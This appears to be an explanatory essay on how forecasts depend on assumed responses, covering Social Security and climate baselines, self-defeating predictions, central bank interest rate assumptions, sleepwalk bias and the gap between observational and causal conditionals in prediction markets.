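The trustees of Social Security, the American public pension system, issue a yearly warning that assumes current law stays in place. The system pays benefits from payroll taxes and trust fund reserves. Once the reserves run out, it can legally pay only what comes in. The Social Security Administration's *2026 OASDI Trustees Report* (2026) projects that the fund for retired workers and survivors can pay full benefits until 2032. If Congress passes no legislation, income would then cover only 78% of benefits, so payments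 would fall by 22%.

This is close to an ideal conditional warning, because the trustees name the actor, the missing action, the date and the size of the harm. Yet few people who follow the subject expect the cut to happen. In 1983, the last time the retirement fund was about to run out of money, Congress passed a law to rescue it a few months before the deadline.

The better-known version of the warning is milder. The headline of the Social Security Administration's press release, *Social Security Board of Trustees* (2026), said the combined retirement and disability funds would last until 2034 and then cover 83% of benefits. But the two funds are legally separate, and the American Academy of Actuaries' *Highlights from the 2026 Social Security Trustees Report* (2026) explains that Congress would have to pass a law to move money between them. The 2034 date therefore assumes that Congress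 passes such a law and then does nothing more. With no new law, the figures are 2032 and 78%.

By law, benefits must fall when the fund is empty, but CBO, unlike the trustees, assumes in its baseline that the government keeps paying them in full, as the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *CBO Releases February 2026 Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026) points out. This exception is why CBO's baseline assumes only that laws "generally" stay the same. Although both projections start from current law, the trustees project that pensioners will lose a fifth of their income from the system, while CBO projects that the government will borrow to cover the difference. Adding CBO's debt to the trustees' benefit cuts would therefore count the same shortfall twice.

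### Warming under policies and under pledges

Climate forecasters face the same choice, complicated by government promises, only some of which are backed by law. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, countries submit plans to cut emissions, called nationally determined contributions. Many have also promised to reach net zero, the point at which they remove as much greenhouse gas from the air as they emit.

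The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) compares policies and promises each year in its *Emissions Gap Report*. The 2026 edition projects warming of 2.8°C by 2100 under current policies and 2.6°C if countries carry out their pledges, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (2026). The newspaper's headline describes the world as "on track" for the lower figure, which assumes that governments will take steps they have not yet arranged. Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026) uses the 2.8°C figure and states that it assumes current policies.

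Climate Action Tracker, a research project that assesses governments' climate efforts, divides the promises into finer categories. These projections are from its *Warming Projections Global Update*, published in November 2026.

| Assumed response | Warming by 2100 | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Current policies | 2.7°C | 2.2–3.4°C |
| Targets for 2030 and 2035 met | 2.6°C | 2.1–3.2°C |
| Binding long-term targets met as well | 2.1°C | 1.7–2.6°C |
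| All announced targets met, including net zero | 1.9°C | 1.5–2.4°C |

"Under current pledges" could mean warming of 2.6°C, 2.1°C or 1.9°C. The targets for the next decade barely change the result, so most of the improvement depends on promises that fall due after today's governments have left office. Climate Action Tracker replaces a 2030 or 2035 target with its own current-policy estimate wherever the target is weaker. Otherwise, a country that promised less than it was already doing would make the pledge scenario look worse than the policy scenario.

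The agreement between UNEP and Climate Action Tracker is weaker evidence than it looks, because UNEP used data from the tracker's 2025 update. Moving from current policies to every announced target lowers the central figure by 0.8°C, while the range for current policies alone spans 1.2°C. In the tax dispute, the choice of baseline outweighed everything else, but a reader who knows exactly which response a climate forecaster assumed is still very uncertain about warming by 2100.

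### The energy agency's two scenarios

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, publishes two scenarios that readers often mistake for forecasts. Its Current Policies Scenario includes only measures that governments have already legislated for or brought into force. Its Stated Policies Scenario adds firmly developed policies that are not yet in force, but leaves out pledges not backed by firm policy. Evans (2026), in *IEA*, remarks that the Current Policies Scenario in effect assumes that governments everywhere abandon the plans they have laid out.

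Assuming that current policy stays in place can involve a prediction about what governments will do. If a government is already writing a regulation, forecasters who leave it out are predicting that it won't be adopted, while those who include it have to judge whether the government will finish. Carbon Brief's *IEA*, on the 2025 edition, describes the Stated Policies Scenario as covering intended policies that the agency considers likely to take effect. The scenario therefore includes some of the forecasters' own expectations about the response.

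The IEA's 2025 *World Energy Outlook* projected 2.9°C of warming by 2100 under current policies and 2.5°C under stated policies. Total demand for fossil fuels would peak before 2030 under stated policies, but demand for oil and gas would keep growing for decades under current policies, according to Axios' *Influential study sees momentum ebbing on cutting global CO2 emissions* (2025). An investor deciding whether to open an oilfield would reach opposite conclusions from the two scenarios.

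People fought over which scenario the IEA should publish. The agency dropped the Current Policies Scenario in 2020, citing the turmoil of the pandemic, and revived it in 2025. In between, its most cautious scenario was the Stated Policies Scenario. Axios reported that Trump administration officials and some analysts considered that scenario unrealistic, and some Republicans complained that the agency was discouraging investment in fossil fuels. The IEA's *Context and scenario design* states, "None of the scenarios are forecasts."

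Part of the 0.4°C difference also comes from more optimistic assumptions about technology in the scenario with extra policies. In the same document the IEA writes that its Current Policies Scenario takes a "generally cautious" view of how fast new energy technologies can spread. If solar panels keep getting cheaper, people will install them even where no new law requires it. Crediting the whole 0.4°C to the extra policies therefore overstates their effect.

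The 2026 edition kept both scenarios, and Evans reports that neither changed much, even though the closure of the Strait of Hormuz had caused what the agency called the largest energy shock in history. He summarises its finding as a world on course for at least 2.4°C of warming. The IEA modelled a possible further response by governments as a separate case, in which oil and gas decline more steeply. Readers can therefore see the effect of that response without guessing how much of it the main scenarios already include.

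### How a baseline ages

A current-policy baseline starts to go out of date before it is published. CBO's February 2026 projections used trade policy as of 20 November 2025 and tax and spending laws as of 14 January 2026. The Supreme Court then ruled on President Trump's tariffs, and CBO had to explain how the ruling affected its figures. Between its January 2025 and February 2026 projections, new laws, economic changes and technical revisions added $1.4 trillion to the deficits projected for 2026 to 2035, according to American Action Forum's *Highlights of CBO’s February 2026 Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026).

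Press coverage that reports only the date when a fund will run out can miss changes in the projection. From one year's report to the next, the trustees' exhaustion date for the combined Social Security funds stayed in the third quarter of 2034, but the projected shortfall over 75 years grew from 3.82% to 4.42% of taxable wages, an increase of almost a sixth.

Climate baselines have moved much further. When countries signed the Paris Agreement, the world was heading for about 4°C of warming, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. By 2025, UNEP's figure for current policies was 2.8°C. A warning of 4°C in 2015 and a warning of 2.8°C now may both be correct projections from the policies in place at the time.

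However, not all of such a change comes from policy. UNEP lowered its current-policy figure from 3.1°C to 2.8°C between 2024 and 2025. Its pledge figure fell from 2.6–2.8°C to 2.3–2.5°C, but UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) attributed 0.1°C of the improvement to changes in method and said that America's withdrawal from the Paris Agreement would cancel another 0.1°C. A year later the pledge figure was back at 2.6°C. Climate Action Tracker's current-policy figure rose from 2.6°C to 2.7°C, mostly because the researchers updated their data and refined their projections. A newspaper that reports each change as governments doing better or worse will often be mistaking a revision of data or methods for a change in policy.

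If policy has tightened for years, assuming that it will now stay fixed may be unrealistic. Some energy forecasters therefore assume it will keep changing. Resources for the Future's *Global Energy Outlook 2026* (2026) compares major energy projections and separates "reference" scenarios from "evolving policies" scenarios. Most reference scenarios assume no new policies. In evolving policies scenarios, policy and technology follow recent trends or the forecasters' own views. The reference group includes the IEA's Current Policies Scenario and projections from ExxonMobil and OPEC, while the evolving policies group includes the IEA's Stated Policies Scenario and a projection from BP.

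A projection that extends the past trend in policy depends on which years the trend is taken from. From 2015 to 2025, projected warming under current policies fell by about 1.2°C. If it fell by the same amount over the next decade, it would reach 1.6°C, which is lower than Climate Action Tracker expects even if every government keeps every promise. But the tracker's figure has hardly moved since 2021, and a forecaster who extended that trend would expect little or no improvement. Both forecasters could say they assume that policy will keep changing at its past rate, so they need to give the rate and the years it comes from.

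### RCP8.5 and "business as usual"

The longest dispute over a climate baseline concerns a scenario called RCP8.5. It is the highest of four "representative concentration pathways" that researchers prepared around 2010 so that climate modelling groups could test the same futures. Each pathway describes how greenhouse gases might build up in the atmosphere during the 21st century, and its number gives the extra heating in 2100, in watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. In its 2013 report, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) associated RCP8.5 with about 4.3°C of warming by the last two decades of the century.

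*RCP 8.5* (Riahi, Rao and colleagues, 2011) describes a scenario in which governments adopt no policies to limit climate change. It combines this baseline with pessimistic assumptions about much else: a population of 12 billion by 2100, slow growth in incomes, slow improvement in energy efficiency and a very large increase in coal use. Carbon dioxide emissions roughly triple over the century. The scenario's heating was near the 90th percentile even among the scenarios without climate policy published by then.

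Many scientists and journalists called RCP8.5 "business as usual". Its creators had encouraged this by describing it as a conservative business-as-usual case. The phrase suggests that current policies and trends continue, and by the late 2010s those included carbon prices, subsidies for renewable energy and falling coal use in many countries. Many studies of floods, crops and heat deaths used RCP8.5, and readers took the results as what would happen without new efforts.

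Hausfather and Peters (2020) argued in a *Nature* comment, *Emissions – the 'business as usual' story is misleading*, that RCP8.5 had always been meant to explore an unlikely, high-risk future. Reaching it would take a fivefold increase in coal use by the end of the century, which is more than some estimates of recoverable coal. They put warming under the policies then in force at around 3°C, compared with nearly 5°C in the worst case. They wanted scientists to keep studying high emissions but stop presenting the worst case as the most likely one, partly because an exaggerated baseline makes cutting emissions look harder and more expensive than it is.

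Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy (2020) defended the scenario a few months later in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions*. They reasoned that warming depends mainly on the total carbon dioxide people have emitted, so a scenario has to get that total right. RCP8.5's total for 2005 to 2020 was within 1% of the real one, closer than any other pathway's. When they extended the comparison to 2050 using the IEA's current and stated policies, RCP8.5 was still the best match. They concluded that it remained useful for someone planning a sea wall or pricing a thirty-year mortgage.

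Hausfather and Peters replied that the match was partly an accident. Emissions from fossil fuels had been lower than in RCP8.5, while estimates of emissions from clearing land had been higher, and the two errors cancelled out. For the match to last until 2050, emissions from land would have to stay high, which few other projections showed. A simpler reason to give the 1% little weight is that the four pathways began from the same place and had barely separated by 2020, so fifteen years of data could do little to distinguish them.

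The two sides were partly talking about different dates. The pathways separate slowly, so a study of risks in the 2040s loses little accuracy by using RCP8.5. Most of the difference comes after 2050, when emissions in RCP8.5 keep climbing, and Schwalm and colleagues offered much less evidence about that period. Hausfather and Peters had the better case for statements about 2100, which produce most of the alarming headlines, and later evidence has strengthened it. UNEP reported in a 2026 summary, reproduced by Desdemona Despair, that fossil fuels have grown more slowly than people predicted ten years ago, and that solar and wind power have outpaced even the most optimistic forecasts. The IEA thinks carbon dioxide emissions may have peaked in 2025, though UNEP considers it too soon to say the same of total greenhouse gas emissions.

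Scenario designers have now reached a similar view. Climate modelling groups coordinate their experiments through the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project, whose seventh round, CMIP7, will inform the next IPCC assessment. Van Vuuren and colleagues set out the scenarios for this round in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7*. They judged that emissions as high as those in SSP5-8.5, the successor to RCP8.5, had become implausible, citing the falling cost of renewable energy, the spread of climate policy and recent emissions trends. Their new "High" scenario has lower emissions than SSP5-8.5 and assumes that governments roll back existing climate policies. Their "Medium" scenario is closer to a continuation of current policy.

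The new high end therefore assumes a response that people can observe, the repeal of climate laws. Climate Action Tracker already describes the United States, Canada and New Zealand as rolling back climate action. Even with lower emissions, the world could become very hot under ordinary policies if the climate is more sensitive to greenhouse gases than the central estimates suggest, or if thawing soils release more carbon than expected. Calling such an outcome "business as usual" would confuse bad luck with a failure to act, just as "worst case" did for the Ebola projection.

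## Forecasts that include the expected response

An expected-response baseline is a projection that includes the response the forecaster thinks likely. A climate scientist using one would estimate which laws governments will pass and project warming from those, rather than assume that governments freeze their policies or keep every promise. The philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of the risk from AI, discussed in a later section, also allows for the response he expects.

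Most people want a forecast of what will happen, and this baseline comes closer to that than the others. It can still differ from the unconditional forecast because it usually assumes only the most likely response. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the owner of a weak dam will repair it this year. The dam has a 1% chance of failing if the owner repairs it and a 60% chance if not. A forecaster who assumes the repair puts the risk at 1%, but the unconditional forecast is (0.80 × 1%) + (0.20 × 60%) = 12.8%. Of that, 12 percentage points come from the case in which the owner does not repair the dam.

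A forecaster who includes the response has to predict what people will do, which is often harder than predicting the hazard. The forecast may also change what they do.

### When the forecast changes the risk

In the Bible, Jonah announces the destruction of Nineveh, the inhabitants repent, and God spares the city. Jonah's announcement was a self-defeating forecast, one whose publication makes the predicted event less likely. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible with economic theory and statistics alone, because any authoritative forecast would change the economic activity it was meant to predict.

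Whether a correct announcement exists depends on how people respond. Suppose the dam's owner spends more on repairs the higher the announced probability of failure, so that announcing a probability p makes the true probability 0.6 − 0.5p. Announcing 40% is then correct, because the true probability becomes 40%. If instead the government orders full repairs whenever the announced figure is above 30%, which cuts the risk to 5%, and otherwise does nothing, which leaves it at 50%, no announced figure can match the resulting risk.

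| Announced probability | True risk if the owner responds gradually | True risk if the government acts above 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 57.5% | 50% |
| 30% | 45% | 50% |
| 40% | 40% | 5% |
| 50% | 35% | 5% |
| 60% | 30% | 5% |

With the gradual response, a forecast of 40% is self-consistent because announcing it makes the risk 40%. Mathematicians call such a value a fixed point. The forecaster can find it by solving p = 0.6 − 0.5p, or by repeatedly revising the announcement to match the risk it produces. Announcing 60% makes the risk 30%, announcing 30% makes it 45%, and announcing 45% makes it 37.5%, with the gap from 40% halving each time.

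With the government's threshold for repairs, no announced forecast is accurate. A forecast of 50% triggers repairs that make it far too high, and a forecast of 5% is far too low because the dam goes unrepaired.

Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, answered Morgenstern by showing that a correct public prediction must exist if the outcome changes continuously with the prediction and stays within fixed limits, as a probability always does. Herbert Simon reached the same result in the same year for election forecasts, which can draw voters to the leader or to the underdog.

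*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives a simple version of the proof. In a square with the announced probability along the bottom and the resulting probability up the side, the two are equal along the diagonal. Any unbroken line from the left edge to the right edge that stays inside the square must touch the diagonal, and where it does, the announced probability matches the resulting one. The government's threshold breaks the line at 30%, exactly where it would have crossed the diagonal.

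A correct announcement may exist that no one can find. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that the forecaster must know how people will respond, including how far they will believe the forecast. If the dam's owner gives the announcement only half as much weight, the true risk becomes 0.6 − 0.25p. The correct figure is now 48%, and announcing 40% leaves the risk at 50%. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

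Sudden jumps can occur when institutions act on thresholds, as they often do. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, gives the example of school counsellors who offer extra help to students whose predicted chances fall below a fixed level. A reader of *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating*, however, thought sudden jumps unusual, comparing them to the case of a friend who deliberately tries to thwart a prediction of their half-marathon time.

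Uncertainty about the threshold can remove the jump. If the forecaster thinks the government's threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 20% and 40%, the chance of repairs rises gradually with the announced risk, and a forecast of about 29% is self-consistent. The forecaster can honestly give that figure, although the actual risk will be either 50% or 5%.

Another solution is to publish a conditional forecast, such as 50% without repairs and 5% with them. Both figures stay correct whatever the government does. In *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) prove that this works when the forecast affects the outcome only through the response named in the condition. Their example is a forecast of COVID-19 cases that leads officials to impose social distancing. If the forecast also frightened people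 into staying at home, the figure for "no distancing order" would depend on what the forecaster announced.

### What research on performative prediction adds

Computer scientists call predictions that influence their own outcomes performative. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) brought the problem into machine learning, where a company may repeatedly retrain a model on data that the model's earlier predictions helped produce. They showed that the retraining settles on a model that fits the data resulting from its own use, broadly when the predictions don't influence people too strongly. In the dam example, the revisions settle on 40% because each extra point announced lowers the risk by only half a point. If it lowered the risk by more than a point, the revisions would swing further from the correct figure each time.

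Later work shows that forecasters may have no incentive to announce the self-consistent figure even when they know it. Forecasting contests often use the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and lower scores are better. If a forecast does not influence the event, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proved that, under any scoring rule with this property, honest reporting can fail to earn the best expected score when the forecast affects the event. In the example with the gradual response, a forecaster gets a slightly better expected score by announcing 42.5% than by announcing 40%, because the exaggeration lowers the true risk to 38.75%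 and an event further from 50% is easier to predict. Errors of more than five to ten percentage points were common in the paper's simulations.

There may also be several self-consistent forecasts. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a newspaper that publishes the probability of a run on a bank, which readers use to decide whether to withdraw their money. In their example, 10%, 60% and 90% would each be correct if announced. Accuracy gives the newspaper no reason to prefer 10%, although the bank's customers would have a strong reason to. A disaster that people try to prevent has at most one self-consistent forecast, provided that a higher forecast never raises the risk.

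Perdomo showed that even when the response changes abruptly, forecasters can achieve a weaker kind of accuracy by choosing at random between announcements. With the government's 30% threshold, a forecaster could announce 30% about 57% of the time and 31% the rest of the time. Over many such dams, about 30% would fail, matching the average forecast. But half of the dams given 30% would fail, compared with 5% of those given 31%, so the forecasts would be useless to anyone living below a particular dam. Perdomo acknowledges that forecasts can match outcomes on average and still be poor. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) proposes answering with a set of values instead of a single number whenever the answer would affect the outcome.

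### How central banks forecast their own response

Central banks have long faced this problem because the response they have to predict is largely their own. They raise or lower a short-term interest rate to keep inflation near a target, so their forecast of inflation two years ahead has to include an assumption about the rates they will set. *The Interest Rate Conditioning Assumption* (Goodhart, 2009) compares three possible assumptions.

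| Assumed interest rate | What a reader can learn from the inflation forecast |
|---|---|
| Stays at its present level | Whether the bank will need to change the rate |
| Follows the path financial markets expect | Whether the bank will need to depart from what investors expect |
| Follows the bank's own planned path | What the bank thinks will happen |

Most central banks began by assuming a constant interest rate in their forecasts, which works like a current-policy baseline. If such a forecast shows 4% inflation against a target of 2%, the bank will probably have to raise rates, so the forecast is effectively a warning. By 2004 many central banks were planning to raise rates gradually, so a constant-rate forecast contradicted their own plans. Goodhart describes a shift around that time to forecasts based on the interest rates that markets expected.

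The market path has a similar weakness. If the forecast shows inflation still above target on that path, investors can infer that rates will probably rise further than they had expected. Once they change their expectations, the assumption behind the forecast is out of date. In his 2024 review of the Bank of England's forecasting, Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, objected that when a committee disagrees with the market path, the forecast it publishes is not its own best guess.

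New Zealand's central bank began publishing its own planned path for interest rates in 1997, followed by Norway's in 2005 and Sweden's in 2007. Forecasts based on these paths are expected-response baselines. Because the bank plans its rates to bring inflation back to target, its forecast will normally show inflation returning there, however serious the problem. To judge how serious it is, readers have to look at the interest rate, since a forecast of 2% inflation is much worse news if it requires rates of 8% rather than 3%. Similarly, a low forecast risk of catastrophe may depend on an enormous effort to prevent it, and readers cannot tell unless the forecaster describes that effort.

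Witmer and Jain (2026), in *Communicating the Future Direction of Policy*, survey practice at nine central banks, and there is still no common method:

- The Bank of England bases its main forecasts on the market path and also publishes forecasts that assume a constant rate. According to its *Tools for endogenous monetary policy analysis*, it assumed a constant rate in its first few reports and added forecasts based on market expectations in May 1998.
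- Norway's central bank publishes its policymakers' own path for the next three years, four times a year. It also compares this path with the one that a simple formula would give.
- The Bank of Canada publishes no path with its forecasts, partly because its governing council agrees only on the current rate decision. It releases the path its staff assumed five years later.

### How well banks predict what they will do

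Even central banks are poor at predicting their own response. Witmer and Jain, who work at the Bank of Canada, found that its staff's forecasts of the policy rate from 2000 to 2019 had little predictive power beyond about six months. The staff also persistently expected higher rates than the bank set. In January 2015 the bank cut its rate, though the staff had projected no cut. Forecasts by professional economists and financial markets have similar weaknesses.

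Part of the reason is that central banks change rates to offset economic shocks that nobody foresaw. If they succeed, inflation returns to target even though the forecast of the rate path was wrong, so the outcome can be easier to predict than the response. A forecaster who doesn't know how people will control a danger may therefore sometimes be right to predict that they will. But this depends on someone with the means and mandate to keep adjusting the response until the danger is under control. A central bank can change its rate several times a year and see what happens to inflation, whereas a government facing a sudden catastrophe may get only one attempt.

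The choice of assumption may affect accuracy less than the debate suggests. *The Empirical (Ir)Relevance of the Interest Rate Assumption for Central Bank Forecasts* compared forecasts from the Bank of England and Brazil's central bank and found hardly any significant differences in accuracy between the assumptions, although in theory the bank's own path should produce the best forecasts and a constant rate the worst. This may be because rate changes take time to affect inflation, so different assumptions barely alter a short-range forecast. The result gives banks more reason to choose the assumption that readers will understand best.

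Readers may also mistake a planned response for a promise. Bergstrom and Karagedikli (2014), in *The Interest Rate Conditioning Assumption*, examined this risk in New Zealand. According to Witmer and Jain, some observers in Canada took the central bank's pandemic commitment to low rates as unconditional and did not expect rates to rise when inflation accelerated. Sweden's central bank fared better when, in April 2022, it published a scenario with higher inflation and showed how it might change its rate in response. By June inflation was close to that scenario, but the bank's new rate path differed from the one in the scenario. Markets hardly reacted, perhaps because the bank had warned in April that its actual response might differ.

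### Sleepwalk bias and its counterexamples

When forecasters predict how other people will respond, they may repeatedly underestimate the response. Schubert called this error sleepwalk bias. His examples in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* were Marx's prediction that the ruling classes would fail to prevent a revolution, predictions of environmental disaster and resource shortages, and Y2K.

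These examples are weaker evidence than they appear. The dominant view of Y2K already allowed for repairs by large organisations in English-speaking countries. As Schubert acknowledged, some of the environmental predictions may have been warnings, in which case their authors were not predicting inaction.

The list of failed prophecies that began with Malthus came from the cartoonist Scott Adams, who made the stronger claim that humanity always finds a way to avoid a slow-moving disaster it can see coming. His other examples were nuclear war, running out of oil and America's debt. Others replied that the deficit had been shrinking but the debt had kept growing, and that the Soviet Union's peaceful collapse had surprised everyone, so it hardly counted as an example of people foreseeing and preventing a disaster. Schubert did not accept Adams's claim either, and said only that people expect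 sleepwalking more often than it happens.

Another participant offered four counterexamples. Diplomats had more than a month to prevent the First World War and failed. Hitler's generals did not stop him from invading the Soviet Union while Germany was still at war with Britain. The crew of the Titanic had over two and a half hours to load the lifeboats, but did not fill them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, traders took reckless risks because they believed the authorities had solved the problem of recessions.

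Schubert replied that it was unclear whether people had merely failed to act in these cases, or whether others had also wrongly predicted that they would. Only wrong predictions of action are evidence of the opposite bias. The traders are the best example, since they relied on a response that did not come. The other three cases show that people can fail badly in a crisis, but they count against Schubert's claim only if observers at the time expected a better response.

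Neither list can show how common the bias is, because people chose the examples after knowing the outcomes. One commenter suggested gathering a representative sample of predictions and warnings and checking what happened, but thought this would be hard. Such a study would also need to record the response each forecaster expected at the time, which many never stated.

In response to these comments, Schubert added a list of circumstances that make sleepwalking more likely: the disaster arrives too fast, people cannot see it clearly, it seems less urgent than their other concerns, they are in conflict or leave the work to others, or the problem is technically harder than they first thought. He guessed that forecasters do not distinguish enough between dangers with these features and dangers without them. If so, they would be too pessimistic about some responses and too optimistic about others,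 and lowering every estimate of risk would not correct the error.

Schubert also warned that sleepwalk bias is not a reason to reduce efforts to prevent a catastrophe, since optimistic predictions can defeat themselves too. If the dam's owner responds gradually, a reassuring forecast of 10% leads to so few repairs that the true risk is 55%.

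## Two meanings of "if": observing inaction and causing it

A forecast of what will happen to a dam "if the owner makes no repairs" can mean two things. Suppose engineers have inspected the dam and only the owner has read their findings. Someone who learns that the owner decided against repairs may infer that the engineers found little wrong, and so estimate a lower risk. But if the owner ordered repairs and a strike prevented them, the lack of repairs is no evidence that the dam is sound, and the risk is higher.

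An observational conditional, written P(X | R), is the probability of X when we learn that R holds. An interventional conditional, written P(X | do(R)), is the probability of X if something outside the situation caused R, as the strike did. The "do" notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

English speakers mark a similar difference when they talk about the past. After a house fire, one neighbour might say, "If nobody called the fire brigade, the fire was small." Another might say, "If nobody had called the fire brigade, the house would have burned down." Both can be right about the same fire. Philosophers call the first sentence an indicative conditional, which people use to say what to conclude if it turns out that nobody called. The second is a counterfactual conditional, used to say what would have happened if the fire had been the same but nobody had called. Philosophers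 disagree about how to analyse both kinds of sentence, so the sentences match the two probabilities only roughly.

Grammar distinguishes the two meanings less clearly in sentences about the future. "If nobody acts, the town will flood" is indicative in form, but a campaigner who says it usually means "if nobody were to act". The forum post *Conditional prediction markets are evidential, not causal* describes the two meanings as "in worlds where thing happens" and "if I make thing happen".

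### How 19% becomes 45%

Suppose a danger is equally likely to be severe or mild. If nobody mitigates it, the probability of catastrophe is 80% for a severe danger and 10% for a mild one. Society can partly tell which kind it faces, so it fails to mitigate only 10% of severe dangers but 70% of mild ones. The table shows these rates applied to 200 such dangers.

| | Severe | Mild | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
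| Dangers | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Dangers society fails to mitigate | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Catastrophes among those 80 | 8 | 7 | 15 |
| Catastrophes if something prevented all mitigation | 80 | 10 | 90 |

Someone who learns only that nobody mitigated knows that the danger is one of the 80. Just 10 of those, or 12.5%, are severe. Fifteen of the 80 end in catastrophe, which is about 19%:

P(X | no mitigation) = (0.125 × 0.80) + (0.875 × 0.10) ≈ 0.19

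If something prevents mitigation whatever the danger, the lack of mitigation is no longer a clue, and severe and mild dangers remain equally likely:

P(X | do(no mitigation)) = (0.50 × 0.80) + (0.50 × 0.10) = 0.45

Both calculations use the same risks of 80% and 10%. They differ only in how much weight they give to the severe case.

The observational figures can make a useful measure look harmful. Suppose mitigation halves the risk, to 40% for severe dangers and 5% for mild ones. Because 90 of the 120 dangers that society mitigates are severe, about 31% of the 120 end in catastrophe, compared with 19% of those it leaves alone. Yet the overall risk would be 22.5% if society mitigated every danger and 45% if it mitigated none.

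A forecaster who wants the unconditional forecast still needs the observational figures. Society mitigates 60% of the time, so the overall risk is (0.40 × 18.75%) + (0.60 × 31.25%), or about 26%. Using 45% and 22.5% instead would give 31.5%, which is too high because society is more likely to mitigate when the danger is greater.

Forecasters run into this problem with real policies. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) points out that someone who is sure mask mandates save lives could still predict more COVID-19 deaths with a mandate than without one, because mandates are most likely when many people are dying. In *Introducing Decision Forecasts*, FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts, had the AI model Claude Opus 5 estimate the probability that an event caused mainly by AI would do more than $1 billion of damage. The estimate was about 62% if the United States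 legislated a pause in training the most advanced AI before the end of 2026, and about 8% if it did not. The model gave the law a 1.5% chance of passing. It reasoned that Congress would probably pass it so quickly only after some great shock, and that the shock, rather than the pause, would make the damage likely.

### When inaction is a bad sign

The bias can also be in the opposite direction. Suppose everyone knows how severe a danger is, but half of societies are careful and half are negligent. A careful society that fails to mitigate still has good hospitals and emergency plans, so its risk of catastrophe is 30%. A negligent society that fails to mitigate has neither, so its risk is 70%. Careful societies fail to mitigate 10% of the time and negligent ones 70% of the time.

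Anyone who learns that a society did not mitigate should think it 87.5% likely to be negligent, which puts the risk at 65%. If something prevented mitigation in careful and negligent societies alike, the risk would be 50%. The 65% figure is too high as a measure of what inaction would do, because it also includes the harm from poor hospitals and missing plans.

An action can also reveal a society's character. In *Prediction market does not imply causation* (2022), the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight discussed a play-money market on whether anyone would launch a nuclear weapon in combat that year. Its prices implied a probability of 18% if NATO declared a no-fly zone over any part of Ukraine, and 5.4% if it did not. Dynomight thought the most likely explanation was that a no-fly zone would lead to clashes between NATO and Russian aircraft. But a declaration might also show that NATO's leaders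 were aggressive and would later send tanks, and one could not tell from the prices which explanation was right.

Both biases can affect the same forecast. A government that ignores a danger may have good private evidence that the danger is mild, or it may be incompetent. No standard correction can therefore turn an observational figure into an interventional one.

### Dynomight's argument about prediction markets

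In a conditional prediction market, people bet on an outcome, and the organiser refunds the bets if a stated condition is not met. The economist Robin Hanson proposed in 1999 that such markets could advise on decisions. Tesla's board, for example, could compare the share price traders expect if it fires Elon Musk with the price they expect if it keeps him. Hanson calls government by this method futarchy.

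Dynomight argues that the method is faulty even if the markets forecast perfectly. Traders get their money back if the condition R fails, so they consider only the worlds where it holds, and the price of a bet on outcome X settles at P(X | R). A decision-maker needs to know what the action would cause, which is P(X | do(R)). The two are equal only if the outcome does not influence the condition and nothing else influences both. For example, Tesla's shares might do badly after Musk's dismissal because falling shares had led to the dismissal, or because the board's chair hated Musk and meant to wreck the company as well as fire him. Betting on the share price six months after a dismissal next week addresses the first problem but not the second.

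The problem can arise even when traders are well informed and reason correctly. In a 2015 forum post, *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, Anders_H imagined an American election in which everyone knows that the winner will have no effect on the risk of a North Korean nuclear attack. There are seven equally likely states of the world, and in two of them an attack would occur whoever won. Hillary Clinton wins in three states, one of which includes an attack, and Jeb Bush wins in four, one of which includes an attack. Market prices would therefore imply a risk of 1/3 under Clinton and 1/4 under Bush, although the interventional figure is 2/7 for both. The market figures differ because the survival of North Korea's leader is linked to both the election result and the attack.

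Decisions may not need the interventional figure. In the discussion below Dynomight's post, Hanson took no position on this, saying only that traders and decision makers should use the same conditional. Evidential decision theory, in which people choose the action that would be the best news about the outcome, seems to favour the observational figure. But a commenter on another post, *No, futarchy doesn't have this EDT flaw*, noted that evidential and causal decision theory agree about everyday choices, while the two kinds of market do not. This is probably because decision makers know their own motives and evidence, so they learn nothing about the danger from their own choice, whereas traders who cannot see those motives do learn about the danger from it.

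### Committing to follow the market

Hanson accepts that the two figures can differ but considers serious cases rare. In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson writes that they differ only when the decision uses information that the prices do not include. The example of severe and mild dangers fits this description. If traders knew as much about the danger as society did, they would learn nothing new from society's failure to mitigate it. Hanson therefore recommends letting the market make the decision, or letting insiders trade in it, and announcing exactly when the decision will come. Anders_H had also proposed committing absolutely to follow the market, though this would limit the decision to a single measure of success.

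Dynomight replies with a bet on two coins. The organiser will flip whichever coin has the higher price when the market closes, pay $1 per contract if it lands heads, and refund all bets on the other. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. Coin A is the better choice on present knowledge. But a trader who expects people to find out which way coin B lands before the market closes can safely pay almost $1 for it. If coin B always lands heads, the contract pays $1, and if it always lands tails, its price collapses and the trader gets a refund.

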